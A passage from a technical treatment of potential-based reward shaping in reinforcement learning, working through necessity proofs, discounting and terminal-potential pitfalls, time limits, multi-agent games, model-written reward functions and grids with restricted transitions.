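Sometimes a different reference state avoids the loop. With the bonus of 1 for standing still in start, we can use start as the reference state. The step from middle to end then has Δ = −0.9, and middle, end and start are three different states. The direct step from middle to start receives a task reward of −0.45, and start becomes the absorbing state, with a shaped value of 10. The detour through end is better in the original environment (0 against −0.45), but the direct step is better in the shaped one (8.55 against 8.1) because it reaches the bonus sooner. An environment with only two states has no third state to use, so the proof still needs the loops.

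### Cycles and the undiscounted case

Parr explains necessity through cycles. In his undiscounted version, the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to 0, since otherwise an agent could profit from going round. This condition gives Δ = 0 directly. The cycle from s through s′ and e back to s and the cycle from s through e back to s both end with the step from e to s. If both add up to 0, subtracting one from the other leaves

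F(s, s′) + F(s′, e) − F(s, e) = 0

Staying in e is also a cycle, so F(e, e) = 0 and the equation implies that Δ = 0 when γ = 1.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a cycle need not add up to 0. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that they must, and notes that potential-based shaping can give positive rewards on individual steps of a cycle. With a potential of −10 in every state and γ = 0.9, every step of every cycle gives a reward of 1. The agent still gains nothing by circling, because every other route also gives 1 per step. Circling helps the agent only if a loop gives more reward than the alternatives, which is what Δ measures.

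For γ = 1, as Klassen spells out, the theorem assumes that there is an absorbing state in which the agent receives no further rewards, and that every policy must reach it with probability 1. The proof can use that state as e. Then there is no bonus for staying in e to subtract, and no pair needs to begin there, because the definition of a potential-based term excludes transitions from the absorbing state.

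The agent can no longer stand still forever, because it would never reach e, so a pair with s = s′ needs a random transition. Let the action "wait" keep the agent in s with probability 0.5 and otherwise send it to e. An agent that always waits stays in s once on average before it leaves, so it collects an average of F(s, s) + F(s, e). An agent that leaves directly collects F(s, e). The difference is F(s, s), which equals Δ for this pair. If the direct action has a task reward of Δ/2 and waiting has none, the best action again differs between the two environments. The same random transition works for two actions that have different bonuses for staying in s.

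### Why the task reward is half of Δ

Many task rewards other than Δ/2 would work in the three-state construction. If the direct step in the example with a bonus of 3 has task reward r, the original Q-values are r for the direct route and 0 for the detour, and the shaped Q-values are r and 3.

| Task reward r | Best action, original | Best action, shaped | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | detour | detour | the same |
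| 0 | both | detour | one of two remains |
| 1.5 | direct | detour | none in common |
| 3 | direct | both | a wrong one is added |
| 4 | direct | direct | the same |

With a task reward of 0, the proof shows only the weak form of necessity, which is that shaping can change the set of optimal policies. Every policy is optimal for this task, so shaping can't make the agent do worse at it.

With r = 3, the agent may break the tie in favour of the detour and lose 3. But a policy that takes the direct route is still optimal in both environments. The strong form, which Wang and colleagues also give, rules this out and requires r to be strictly between 0 and Δ. At r = Δ/2, the right action's advantage before shaping equals its disadvantage afterwards. The loss grows as r approaches Δ. With r = 2.9, the agent still takes the detour and loses 2.9.

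Jenner and colleagues prove the weak form. They call a shaping term F optimality-preserving if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and all dynamics under consideration. When the task reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal when an optimality-preserving F is the only reward.

Their proof that such a term is potential-based compares two infinite trajectories from the same state. They choose dynamics under which the agent can follow either one with certainty. If every policy is optimal under F alone, every step along a trajectory is optimal, so each state's optimal value equals the shaping reward for the step from it plus γ times the next state's optimal value. Applying this at every step shows that the first state's optimal value equals the discounted sum of F along the trajectory. This holds for both trajectories,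 so their sums are equal. If, for each state, all trajectories from it have the same sum, F is potential-based by the converse of the telescoping argument.

The three-state construction compares shorter routes that meet again in e, and the agent needs only two actions. A long trajectory can visit one state many times and move to a different next state each time, so making every step certain requires a separate action for each of those next states.

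A suitable task reward turns any weak failure into a strong one. Suppose that for some dynamics F alone gives some policies a higher expected return than others from the same state. Let the task reward be

R = −F/2

The shaped reward is then R + F = F/2. A policy optimal in the original environment must have the lowest possible return under F, and one optimal in the shaped environment must have the highest. By assumption, not all policies have the same return under F, so no policy can be optimal in both environments.

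In the example with a bonus of 3, this task reward is −1.5 for the step to middle. The detour is worth −1.5 in the original environment and 1.5 in the shaped one, while the direct route is worth 0 in both. The two routes therefore differ by 1.5 in each environment, as they do with a task reward of 1.5 for the direct step.

The choice R = −F/2 also supplies the missing step in the argument about returns, because the shaping term reverses the order of all policies for this task. This choice is possible only because the theorem fixes F before R.

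### Stochastic games

The same construction works in a stochastic game, where several players act in one environment and the next state and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. Each player may receive a shaping term with its own potential. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a potential shifts a player's value by the same constant for every combination of policies, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

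The paper contrasts this with a bonus that rewards one agent when another does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The bonus adds the other player's reward to each player's own.

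| Choices | Original rewards | Rewards with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| one defects | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The two games share no equilibrium, though the designer may want that here. The bonus depends on the players' actions even when the state stays the same, so it can't come from a potential that depends only on the state.

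In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove both sufficiency and necessity for Nash equilibria. They point out that Devlin and Kudenko's paper from the same year proved only sufficiency for games. For necessity, they use the three-state environment and let player 1 alone decide which route the game takes. Player 1 receives Δ/2 for the direct step and 0 for every other transition. The other players cannot affect player 1's rewards, so in every equilibrium player 1 takes the route with the higher value. If Δ is positive, that route is the direct one in the original game and the detour in the shaped game.

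This argument gives the strong form, although Lu and colleagues claim only that such a game "may exist" in their theorem. Their shaping terms depend on the two states but not on the actions, so their proof does not need the step for action-dependent bonuses. They also do not cover pairs that form a loop.

More seriously, their table of values omits the shaping reward for staying in the absorbing third state, e, although their dynamics keep the game there forever. They compute the discrepancy as F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e) − F(s, e), which is correct only if F(e, e) = 0.

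If every step earns a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a discrepancy of 0.9, so player 1 receives a task reward of 0.45 for the direct step.

| Player 1's action | Original Q-value | Shaped value by their formulas | Shaped value with the repeated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.45 | 1.45 | 10.45 |
| detour | 0 | 1.9 | 10 |

By Lu and colleagues' formulas, the best action changes. But once we include the bonus for staying in the third state, the direct route remains the best, because a constant bonus is potential-based when γ is below 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they set the value of terminal states to zero. Their table is correct if the game stops in the third state and gives no more bonuses. If the game continues there, first subtracting F(e, e) from every shaping reward repairs the proof.

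*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) extends both sufficiency and necessity to mean field games, which describe a very large population of similar agents by their distribution over states. The potential depends on an agent's own state and on this distribution, and the shaping reward is the new potential minus the old one, without a discount factor. The paper proves necessity in the strong form. If a shaping term is not potential-based, then for some initial distribution, transition dynamics, time horizon and task reward, no equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original one. The paper's counterexample uses a task reward that penalises agents for being in crowded places.

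## Step bonuses, missing discounts and terminal potentials

Some bonuses are so close to the potential-based form that a designer can easily mistake them for safe ones. The three-state environment can illustrate how they fail if the direct step has a task reward of 5.9, the step from middle to end has 6, and every other step has 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 5.9 and the detour is worth 0.9 · 6 = 5.4, so the agent should go directly to end.

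### A bonus for every step

Suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step. As the necessity proof showed, this bonus comes from a potential of −10 in every state. If the agent keeps collecting the bonus in the end state forever, each route gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the direct route still has the higher return. But most programs stop an episode when the agent reaches an end state. The direct route then gains only 1, while the detour gains 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

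| Bonus | Direct | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 per step, forever | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| 1 per step, until the agent reaches end | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The detour now wins only because it takes longer. A bonus of b per step adds 0.9b more to the detour than to the direct route, so any bonus above about 0.56 changes the best action. If the agent could also wait in start, it would never leave, because waiting forever earns 10. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn that in tasks that end, repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

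A penalty for every step has the opposite bias. With the task rewards from the Bellman proof, where the direct route was worth 5 and the detour 5.4, a penalty of 1 per step until the agent reaches end gives 4 and 3.5. The agent then takes the direct route although the detour is better. (This is no objection to a time penalty that belongs to the task itself, as in the 1999 grids, since there the designer really does want a short route.)

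To make the step bonus safe in an episode that stops, the designer can set the potential of end to 0 and leave the other potentials at −10. The step into end then has a shaping reward of 0 + 10 = 10. The direct route gains 10, and the detour gains the same amount, 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10. The larger final reward replaces the bonuses the agent would have collected in end.

### A progress bonus without the discount

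An obvious way to reward progress is to use the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as a bonus, without discounting the new potential by γ. This bonus was safe in Klassen's row of four states because rewards there were not discounted. It can't be used safely with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 10 and 0 for the start, middle and end states.

| Transition | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.9 · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
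| start to end | −2 | −2 |
| start to middle | 8 | 7 |
| middle to end | −10 | −10 |

With the undiscounted difference, the direct route is worth 5.9 − 2 = 3.9 and the detour 8 + 0.9 · (6 − 10) = 4.4. The correct term gives 3.9 and 3.4. The agent gains 10 for reaching middle and loses 10 when it leaves, but the loss comes a step later and counts for only 9. The agent keeps the remaining 1, which is also the route discrepancy:

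Δ = (1 − γ)(Φ(middle) − Φ(end)) = 0.1 · 10 = 1

More generally, if the shaping term uses a discount factor β and the environment uses γ, the discrepancy is (β − γ)(Φ(middle) − Φ(end)), so β must equal γ.

A potential that is highest at the goal makes Δ negative, so the mistake favours the direct route. With task rewards of 5 and 6 again, and potentials of 0, 5 and 10, the progress bonus gives a return of 5 + 10 = 15 for the direct route and 5 + 0.9 · (6 + 5) = 14.9 for the detour, although the detour is better under the task rewards alone.

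With γ = 0.99, the discrepancy in the first example is only 0.1, but it can add up over many steps. Suppose the agent can stay in middle for a task reward of 0. With the progress bonus, staying gives 0 and leaving gives 6 − 10 = −4, so the agent stays forever, however close γ is to 1. With the correct term, each step of staying has a shaping reward of 0.99 · 10 − 10 = −0.1. The discounted sum over an endless stay is −10, which is also the shaping reward for leaving. The two options then differ only in task reward, which is 6 for leaving and 0 for staying, so the agent leaves.

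Khabibullaev and Dandekar separate the two effects by writing the correct term as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress, and the second penalizes being in a state with a high potential. If the potentials are negative, the penalty becomes a small reward, which is why the agents received 0.01 per step for turning on the spot at the start. Summed without discounting, these rewards would total 3.24 over a full episode of 324 steps at that distance from the goal, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Dropping the second part would remove these rewards, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

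Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof of sufficiency that shows what the discount does. Instead of following a trajectory, he counts how often a policy enters and leaves each state, with later visits discounted. Let μ(s) be the probability that the agent starts in s. Every departure from s follows either a start there or an arrival one step earlier, so

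departures(s) = μ(s) + γ · arrivals(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s) for each arrival and subtracts Φ(s) for each departure. The total for the state is

Φ(s) · [γ · arrivals(s) − departures(s)] = −Φ(s)μ(s)

No policy can change this amount, because it depends only on where the agent starts. If the designer leaves out γ, the total becomes −Φ(s)μ(s) + (1 − γ)Φ(s) · arrivals(s), and the agent can increase it by entering states with high potential. On the detour, the single arrival in middle adds 0.1 · 10 = 1.

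Grześ also presents this calculation as a way to show necessity without hand-built environments. The calculation shows how an unsafe term makes the total depend on the policy, but a full proof still needs an environment for every unsafe term, which the three-state construction provides.

### End states with different potentials

Suppose an agent in a state with potential 0 can move in one step to either of two end states. The first has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 5, and the second has a task reward of 2 and a potential of 0. If the episode stops on arrival, the shaped returns are

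1 + 0.9 · 5 − 0 = 5.5

2 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 = 2

The agent chooses the wrong end state, although the shaping term has the correct form and discount, because the program ends the episode before later shaping rewards can cancel the extra 4.5. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the agent never stops moving. Under that assumption, each repeated move in the first end state has a shaping reward of 0.9 · 5 − 5 = −0.5. These rewards add up to −5, or −4.5 after discounting for the step it takes to get there, which brings the return back to 1.

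Grześ illustrates the problem with larger numbers. One end state has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping changes the best action for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. As he explains, the shaping terms telescope, so after N steps the shaped return differs from the original by γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence s₀, but its actions determine where and when the episode ends, so the first term can change which policy is optimal. Grześ therefore requires Φ(s_N) = 0 whenever an episode stops in s_N.

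In 2010 he had proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero instead. This only moves the problem back by a step. In the three-state environment with potentials of 2, 10 and 0, the direct route would be worth 5.9 and the detour 7 + 0.9 · 6 = 12.4, because the agent would keep the potential of middle. If the terminal potential is zero and the final step keeps its shaping reward, that reward is −Φ(s), which cancels any earlier gain or loss in potential.

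Bahrpeyma states more generally that what remains at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions, and that a zero potential is the standard way to ensure this. Giving all end states the same non-zero potential is not enough when γ is below 1, because that potential is multiplied by γ^N, which depends on how long the agent takes. The step bonus fails for this reason. Its potential of −10 in end leaves −9 on the direct route and −8.1 on the detour, and the difference of 0.9 is the detour's extra bonus.

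In a game, a terminal potential can create a new equilibrium. In a two-step example from Grześ, the first player can choose a safe outcome worth 9 or a branch in which the players receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. A mismatch cannot be an equilibrium, because the first player would do better by taking the safe outcome. But if the mismatch has a potential of 100 and γ = 0.9, the term left over when the game stops after two steps adds 81, so the players prefer to mismatch.

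Grześ makes an exception to his rule that terminal states have a potential of 0 for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-max assumes that anything it has not yet tried often enough leads to the highest possible value, which makes it explore. Its plans stop at the first unknown state, so unknown states act as terminal states within the plan. If their potentials were all 0, shaping would not change the plans, so even an excellent potential could not guide exploration. Grześ shows that R-max keeps its optimism if unknown states have any non-negative potentials and true terminal states have a potential of 0, whatever the potentials of the other known states. Earlier work had required the potential to be at least V* in every state, which Grześ attributes to an extra term in its derivation.

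### Tasks without discounting

When γ = 1, the 1999 theorem assumes that every policy is certain to reach an absorbing state s₀, which gives no further rewards. *SSP Weak Conditions*, a paper on problems of this kind, calls a policy that is sure to finish "proper". Requiring every policy to be proper matters even if a sensible agent would finish under the original rewards, because the shaped rewards can give it a reason not to.

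Let γ = 1, keep the potentials of 2, 10 and 0, and suppose again that the agent can stay in middle for a task reward of 0.

| Behaviour from start | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| detour | 6 | 4 |
| go to middle and stay | 0 | 8 |

The agent gains 8 for moving to middle and never loses it if it stays there. With discounting, the shaping reward for staying would be negative at every step, but without discounting it is zero. The worst policy becomes the best one, even though the shaping term is potential-based and the potential of end is 0.

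The grids from 1999 avoid this because a fifth of all moves go in a random direction, so any agent eventually reaches the goal by chance. For tasks without such randomness, Grześ instead requires that the agent can reach a goal from any state, that it receives no further rewards once there, and that every other state has a negative reward. The total reward of an agent that never finishes then falls without limit. A bounded potential can't offset that loss, so endless policies are never optimal, with or without shaping.

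The Bellman proof also needs every policy to finish, because it relies on the equation having only one solution. For γ below 1, the discount made the Bellman operator a contraction. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that it is still a contraction when γ = 1 and all policies are proper, if we weight the errors suitably. We fix the value of the absorbing state at 0, give each other state s a weight w(s) equal to the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish from there, and divide the error in each state by its weight. If no weighted error exceeds d, the unweighted error in s after one more round is at most d times the expected weight of the next state, which is at most w(s) − 1 because the agent has used up a step. Each round therefore multiplies the largest weighted error by at most (w − 1)/w, where w is the largest weight. In the three-state environment without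 the option to stay, start has weight 2 and middle has weight 1, so the factor is 1/2.

Klassen's definition of a potential-based term covers all transitions except those that begin in s₀. Without this exemption, the necessity half of the theorem would be false, because some harmless terms would not be potential-based. Suppose a table of shaping rewards contains a 7 for the repeated move in s₀ and fits a potential everywhere else. The table is harmless because the agent receives no rewards after it arrives in s₀, but no potential could produce the 7, since Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) is always 0. When γ is below 1, the agent does collect rewards for the repeated move, so the definition has to include it.

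Without discounting, the potential of s₀ can be set to 0 because adding the same constant to every potential leaves each bonus, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), unchanged. In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Subtracting 9 from each gives −9, −6, −3, 0 and 0, with the same bonuses. Shaping changes each Q-value by Φ(s₀) − Φ(s), which equals −Φ(s) once Φ(s₀) is 0. The actions in each state rank in the same order with either set of potentials.

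All this assumes a single absorbing state. If a task has two end states with potentials of 5 and 0 and task rewards of 1 and 2, the shaped returns without discounting are 6 and 2. Continuing the episode does not help, because staying in either end state earns a shaping reward of Φ − Φ = 0. Grześ points out that requiring shaping rewards in goal states to be zero therefore does not prevent the error. The 1999 model prevents it, but only if the designer applies it literally. The two goals are then either the same state s₀, with one potential, or ordinary states from which the agent takes one more step to s₀, which subtracts the goal's potential from the return.

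When γ = 1, Grześ's count of arrivals gives the exact condition for keeping the ranking of policies the same. An agent that is sure to finish arrives in an end state exactly once, so if all end states have the same potential C, the leftover term is C for every policy and the ranking doesn't change. If their potentials differ, the agent can increase the leftover term by choosing where to finish.

### Time limits

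A time limit can make any state the last one of an episode. If the program stops the agent in the three-state environment after one step, the detour ends in the state middle. How the program should treat its potential of 10 depends on why the limit exists.

If the limit is part of the task, the agent can no longer collect the 6, and the detour is worth 0. Middle is then an end state, and by Grześ's rule its potential must be 0 in this episode, but Middle can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ justifies this switch with Devlin and Kudenko's result for potentials that change over time.

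If the limit only serves to keep training episodes short, the original task continues after the cut. The learner should then add its own estimate of the value that would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. The original value of middle is 6, so its shaped value is 6 − 10 = −4. The table shows how each treatment of the potential combines with each treatment of the future value. The shaped value of the direct route is 3.9 in every case.

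| Potential of middle at the cut | Value added for what follows | Estimate for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 7 + 0.9 · (−4) = 3.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | −4 | −2 + 0.9 · (−4) = −5.6 |

If the task continues, the detour is worth 5.4 and the correct estimate is 3.4. If the task really stops, the detour is worth 0 and the correct estimate is −2. The other two combinations of potential and future value give the wrong estimate for both tasks. With a potential of 10 and no future value, the agent prefers the detour and earns nothing.

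Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the time limit and treat the last state as non-terminal. They show that shaping then does not change the errors their algorithm uses to estimate advantages, as long as the algorithm bootstraps correctly at the limit, true end states have potential 0, and the program does not rescale the rewards. Their program did rescale them, so this held only approximately.

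If returns stop at the time limit, the leftover term is at most γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, and the gap between two policies' returns can change by at most twice that bound. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.04 for this 324-step limit, but it would be 0.78 for a limit of 25 steps. Adding a constant to the potentials of all non-terminal states has a similar effect. For example, adding 1 lowers the shaping total by 1 in an episode that reaches an end state, but by only about 0.96 in one that runs out of time at 324 steps.

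Setting the potential to 0 at the time limit can also mislead an agent that can't observe how much time is left. In Müller and Kudenko's 2025 grid, such agents kept returning to a place where time had run out.

### Rewards from language and vision models

Designers increasingly let an AI model write the bonus or supply the potential. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a language model, to write reward functions in Python for small grid tasks and simulated robots. They claim no guarantee, noting that these functions need not be potential-based because nothing enforces the discount and the code may penalize standing still.

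In their audit, one of the two main failures was "reward flooding", in which shaping rewards pile up even though the agent doesn't complete the task. On an easy task with a key and a door, agents succeeded in 99.8% of episodes without shaping and 85.3% with the model's first reward function. On a small grid with lava, the rates were 64.4% and 38.2%. Their remedy is to train briefly, look for warning signs, such as an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, and have the model revise the reward function. In a larger grid with a key and a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with revised rewards.

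Such a check finds a bad reward only after an agent has exploited it. It also does not show that the revision step caused the gain. Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot and revised versions the same instructions, using three language models on two tasks, and found no significant difference in any of the six comparisons after correcting for multiple tests.

An agent cannot collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues note that the bonus can still change which trajectory is best. The bonus is easy to convert to a potential if the state includes whether the milestone has been reached. For a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key, with γ = 0.99, the potential is 0.2/0.99 ≈ 0.202 in every non-terminal state where the agent holds the key and 0 in all other states. The agent still receives 0.2 for the pickup, but then loses about 0.002 on each step while it holds the key and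 0.202 on the step that ends the episode.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the conditions that a model-written bonus drops. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and labels one as closer to the goal. A network learns a score for each state from these choices, and the method maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The shaping term includes γ, end states have a potential of 0, and the program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored transitions whenever the potential changes. Wrong answers from the vision model can therefore slow learning, but they don't change the optimal policies.

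The upper limit of 0.9 is meant to help the agent learn. Reaching the goal has a task reward of 1, so the final step has a shaped reward of at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the state before the goal had a potential of 1.5, the final step would have a shaped reward of −0.5. Finishing would still be optimal, because waiting forever would have a shaped return of −1.5, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid the goal.

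*PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) claims the theorem's guarantee without meeting the terminal condition. The agent places capacitors on a chip, and a simulator scores only the finished layout. A layout's potential is higher when capacitors are close to the measurement point and lower when they cluster together. Yang's proof compares trajectories with the same first and last state, for which the shaping rewards cancel. But the agent's task is to choose the last state, and without discounting, shaping adds the finished layout's potential to its score, up to a constant.

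Suppose one layout has a score of 17 and a potential of 1, and another has a score of 16 and a potential of 3. With full shaping the totals are 18 and 19, so the worse layout ranks higher. Yang multiplies the shaping rewards by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. At a weight of 0.5 the two layouts tie, and at 0 the better one is ahead by 1. The agent therefore finishes training on the right objective because of the falling weight, not the theorem. On the larger of two chip grids, shaping improved the simulator's cost from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. That gain does not depend on the guarantee, since the simulator measured it without the potential. Setting the potential of finished layouts to 0 would also secure the guarantee.

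*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* does not claim the guarantee. It gives its agent a score for each step of a proof: 1 if the whole proof succeeds, and otherwise −0.05 for a step before the first error and −0.1 from the error onwards. For any one proof, the paper sets the final potential to 0, takes γ = 1 and works backwards to potentials whose differences equal the scores. This is always possible, but the potentials differ from proof to proof. In a successful three-step proof, the starting state, an empty proof, has a potential of −3. In a failed attempt at the same theorem, with scores of −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, that state has a potential of 0.25, so no single function of the state gives both potentials.

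The paper's ideal potential is the probability that the agent will complete the proof. This is 1 for a finished proof and 0 for a failed one, which breaks Grześ's rule. The violation is harmless here because the task reward is also 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting the leftover term only doubles that reward.

*PGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, also borrows the form of the theorem. It estimates a state's potential from the results of a group of attempts that pass through that state, and uses the differences between successive potentials to judge individual actions. The paper notes that the classical guarantee concerns fixed potentials, and presents its own estimates as a way to assign credit.

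## A grid with partly known walls: how much freedom the necessity proof needs

In the necessity proof, we choose the transitions as well as the task reward. To show that a bonus is unsafe, we usually let the agent step from s to s′, from s′ to e, and also directly from s to e. In a grid where every move leads to a neighbouring cell, no three cells are connected in this way. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move changes the colour. Two moves from s lead to a cell of the same colour as s, and one move leads to a cell of the other colour, so the agent cannot reach e from s in both one move and two.

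A designer who knows that the task is in a grid could therefore object that the proof's environment can never occur. Ng and colleagues allow for this objection, since they claim that other shaping terms can mislead the agent only without further assumptions about the MDP. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the necessity half a partial converse and point out that it assumes complete dynamics, meaning that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that a designer who rules out some transitions usually gains very little.

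### Transition graphs

A transition graph consists of the states, the actions, the discount factor and a list of the transitions (s, a, s′) that the designer considers possible. An MDP is compatible with the graph if it gives probability 0 to every transition not on the list. It may also give probability 0 to some listed transitions, so the graph expresses only partial knowledge of which transitions can happen.

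Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 2 grid. The agent cannot move directly between the two cells on the left, up on the right, or diagonally. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it cannot stand still either.

| Cell | Possible next cells |
|---|---|
| top left | top right |
| top right | top left, bottom right |
| bottom right | bottom left |
| bottom left | bottom right |

An agent that goes down never gets back up, but the designer may still be unsure about the rest. One compatible MDP has another wall below the top right cell, while in a second MDP the move down always succeeds.

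A shaping term now needs values only for the listed transitions, which gives the designer some freedom. A 10 × 10 grid has 360 moves between neighbouring cells but 10,000 ordered pairs of cells. If a table of shaping rewards contains a stray 7 for a jump between opposite corners, the table fails the test with the route discrepancy Δ, even though no agent can make that jump and collect the 7.

There is no further freedom for the moves that remain possible if the graph has what Jenner and colleagues call distinguishing actions. This means that whenever the agent could get from s to two different next states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. In the small grid, only the top right cell has two possible next cells, and the actions "left" and "down" distinguish them.

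On such a graph, a bounded shaping term F preserves the optimal policies for every compatible MDP and every task reward if and only if some bounded potential Φ satisfies F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on all listed transitions. The 1999 result is the special case where every transition is listed.

### Equal returns for all trajectories

Suppose the designer of the small grid adds a bonus of 1 for the step down from top right to bottom right, and nothing for any other step. With a task reward of zero, as before, a safe shaping term must leave every policy optimal. From top right, the agent can move back and forth along the top row forever and collect 0, or it can go down and collect 1. The second policy is better, so the bonus is unsafe.

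In general, a safe term must give the same discounted sum to every infinite trajectory that starts in a given state. If this sum is W(s), the potential is −W(s), by the converse of the telescoping argument. In the small grid, a potential of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere makes the bonus safe.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| top right to bottom right | 1 | 1 |
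| bottom right to bottom left | 0 | −1.11 |
| bottom left to bottom right | 0 | 1 |
| steps within the top row | 0 | 0 |

The charge of 1.11 cancels the bonus after discounting, both on the first visit to the bottom right cell and on every return.

When the task reward is zero, every policy is optimal. A term F that never changes the optimal policies on a transition graph, whatever the task reward, must therefore give all policies the same expected return. Adding F to any task reward then shifts all returns equally, so the order of any two policies stays the same. If F only has to work for a single known task, keeping the best policies is much easier than keeping the whole order.

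### Where distinguishing actions enter the proof

The appendix to Jenner and colleagues' paper first rules out bonuses that depend on the action, much as the necessity proof did. It then compares two infinite trajectories, which requires compatible dynamics that make every step of both certain. No such dynamics exist if the trajectories take the same action in the same state but move to different next states, because one action cannot lead to both with certainty. The appendix therefore switches one of the two steps to a distinguishing action, which leaves the sum of shaping rewards unchanged because F does not depend on the action.

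This works if the trajectories go from each state to at most two different next states, but it can fail if there are three. Suppose the agent has two actions in some state, and each could lead to any of three next states. Every pair of next states has its distinguishing actions. But if a trajectory visits the state three times and goes to a different next state each time, two actions can't make all three transitions certain.

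The theorem is still true, because it is enough to change one exit at a time. Choose for every state s one next state n(s) that the agent can reach from it. An agent that always takes the chosen exits follows a single infinite trajectory from each state. Let W(s) now be the discounted sum of shaping rewards along that trajectory, so that

W(s) = F(s, n(s)) + γW(n(s))

Now take any other listed transition, from s to s′. Distinguishing actions allow a compatible MDP in which one action leads from s to n(s) for certain, another leads from s to s′ for certain, and the agent can take the chosen exit in every other state. Any remaining actions can lead wherever the graph allows. Since every policy must be optimal under F alone, the policy of always taking the chosen exits is optimal too, and the optimal value of each state is W(s). The two actions in s must also have equal Q-values:

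F(s, s′) + γW(s′) = W(s)

With Φ = −W, this becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The chosen exits satisfy the same equation by the definition of W, so F has the potential-based form on every listed transition. If |F| never exceeds C, then |Φ| never exceeds C/(1 − γ).

The difference between the two sides of the equation, F(s, s′) + γW(s′) − W(s), replaces the Δ of the three-state construction. If every state can reach e in one step and we choose e as the exit everywhere, the difference equals Δ. In the small grid, we can choose the top left cell as the exit from the top right cell. All chosen exits then have a shaping reward of 0, so W is 0 everywhere, and the difference for the step down is 1.

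Setting the task reward to R = −F/2 again turns Jenner and colleagues' weak form of necessity into the strong one. Here R is −0.5 for the step down. Without shaping, staying in the top row is worth 0 and going down is worth −0.5, so the agent should stay. With shaping, going down is worth 0.5, so the agent leaves the top row and can never return. This failure does not require jumps across the grid.

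### A test for grids without one-way moves

The proof also gives a test for larger grids. In the 10 × 10 grid, the 100 chosen exits fix the potential, and a program then has to check the other 260 moves. If the agent can undo every step, a simpler test works without following any trajectory to infinity.

Jenner and colleagues call a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end a diamond, and they compare the discounted rewards of the two routes. The difference corresponds to curl in physics, a measure of local rotation that must be zero for a force field to come from a potential. They prove that F is potential-based if this difference is zero for every diamond, provided that any two steps from the same state can each be followed by one more step that leads to a common state.

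A grid in which every step is reversible always meets this condition, because the agent can step back to where it came from. It is then enough to look at trips to a neighbouring cell and back. Suppose that for each cell s, the trip

F(s, x) + γF(x, s)

has the same total c(s) for every neighbour x. For two neighbouring cells s and x, this gives two equations, one for the trip from s and one for the trip from x:

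F(s, x) + γF(x, s) = c(s)

F(x, s) + γF(s, x) = c(x)

Multiply the second by γ and subtract it from the first:

(1 − γ²) F(s, x) = c(s) − γc(x)

So F is potential-based with Φ(s) = −c(s)/(1 − γ²). Conversely, every potential-based term gives the trip a total of −(1 − γ²)Φ(s), whichever neighbour the agent visits. With γ = 0.9, dividing the total by −0.19 recovers the potential.

The table applies the test to two bonuses in a cell away from the edge of an open grid, again with γ = 0.9.

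| Trip | 1 for each step right | 1 for each step right, −1 for each step left |
|---|---|---|
| right and back | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| left and back | 0.9 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 |
| up and back | 0 | 0 |

The first bonus clearly fails. The second, a progress bonus without the discount, fails by a small amount. If the designer uses the column number k as a potential with the correct discount, all three trips total −0.19k.

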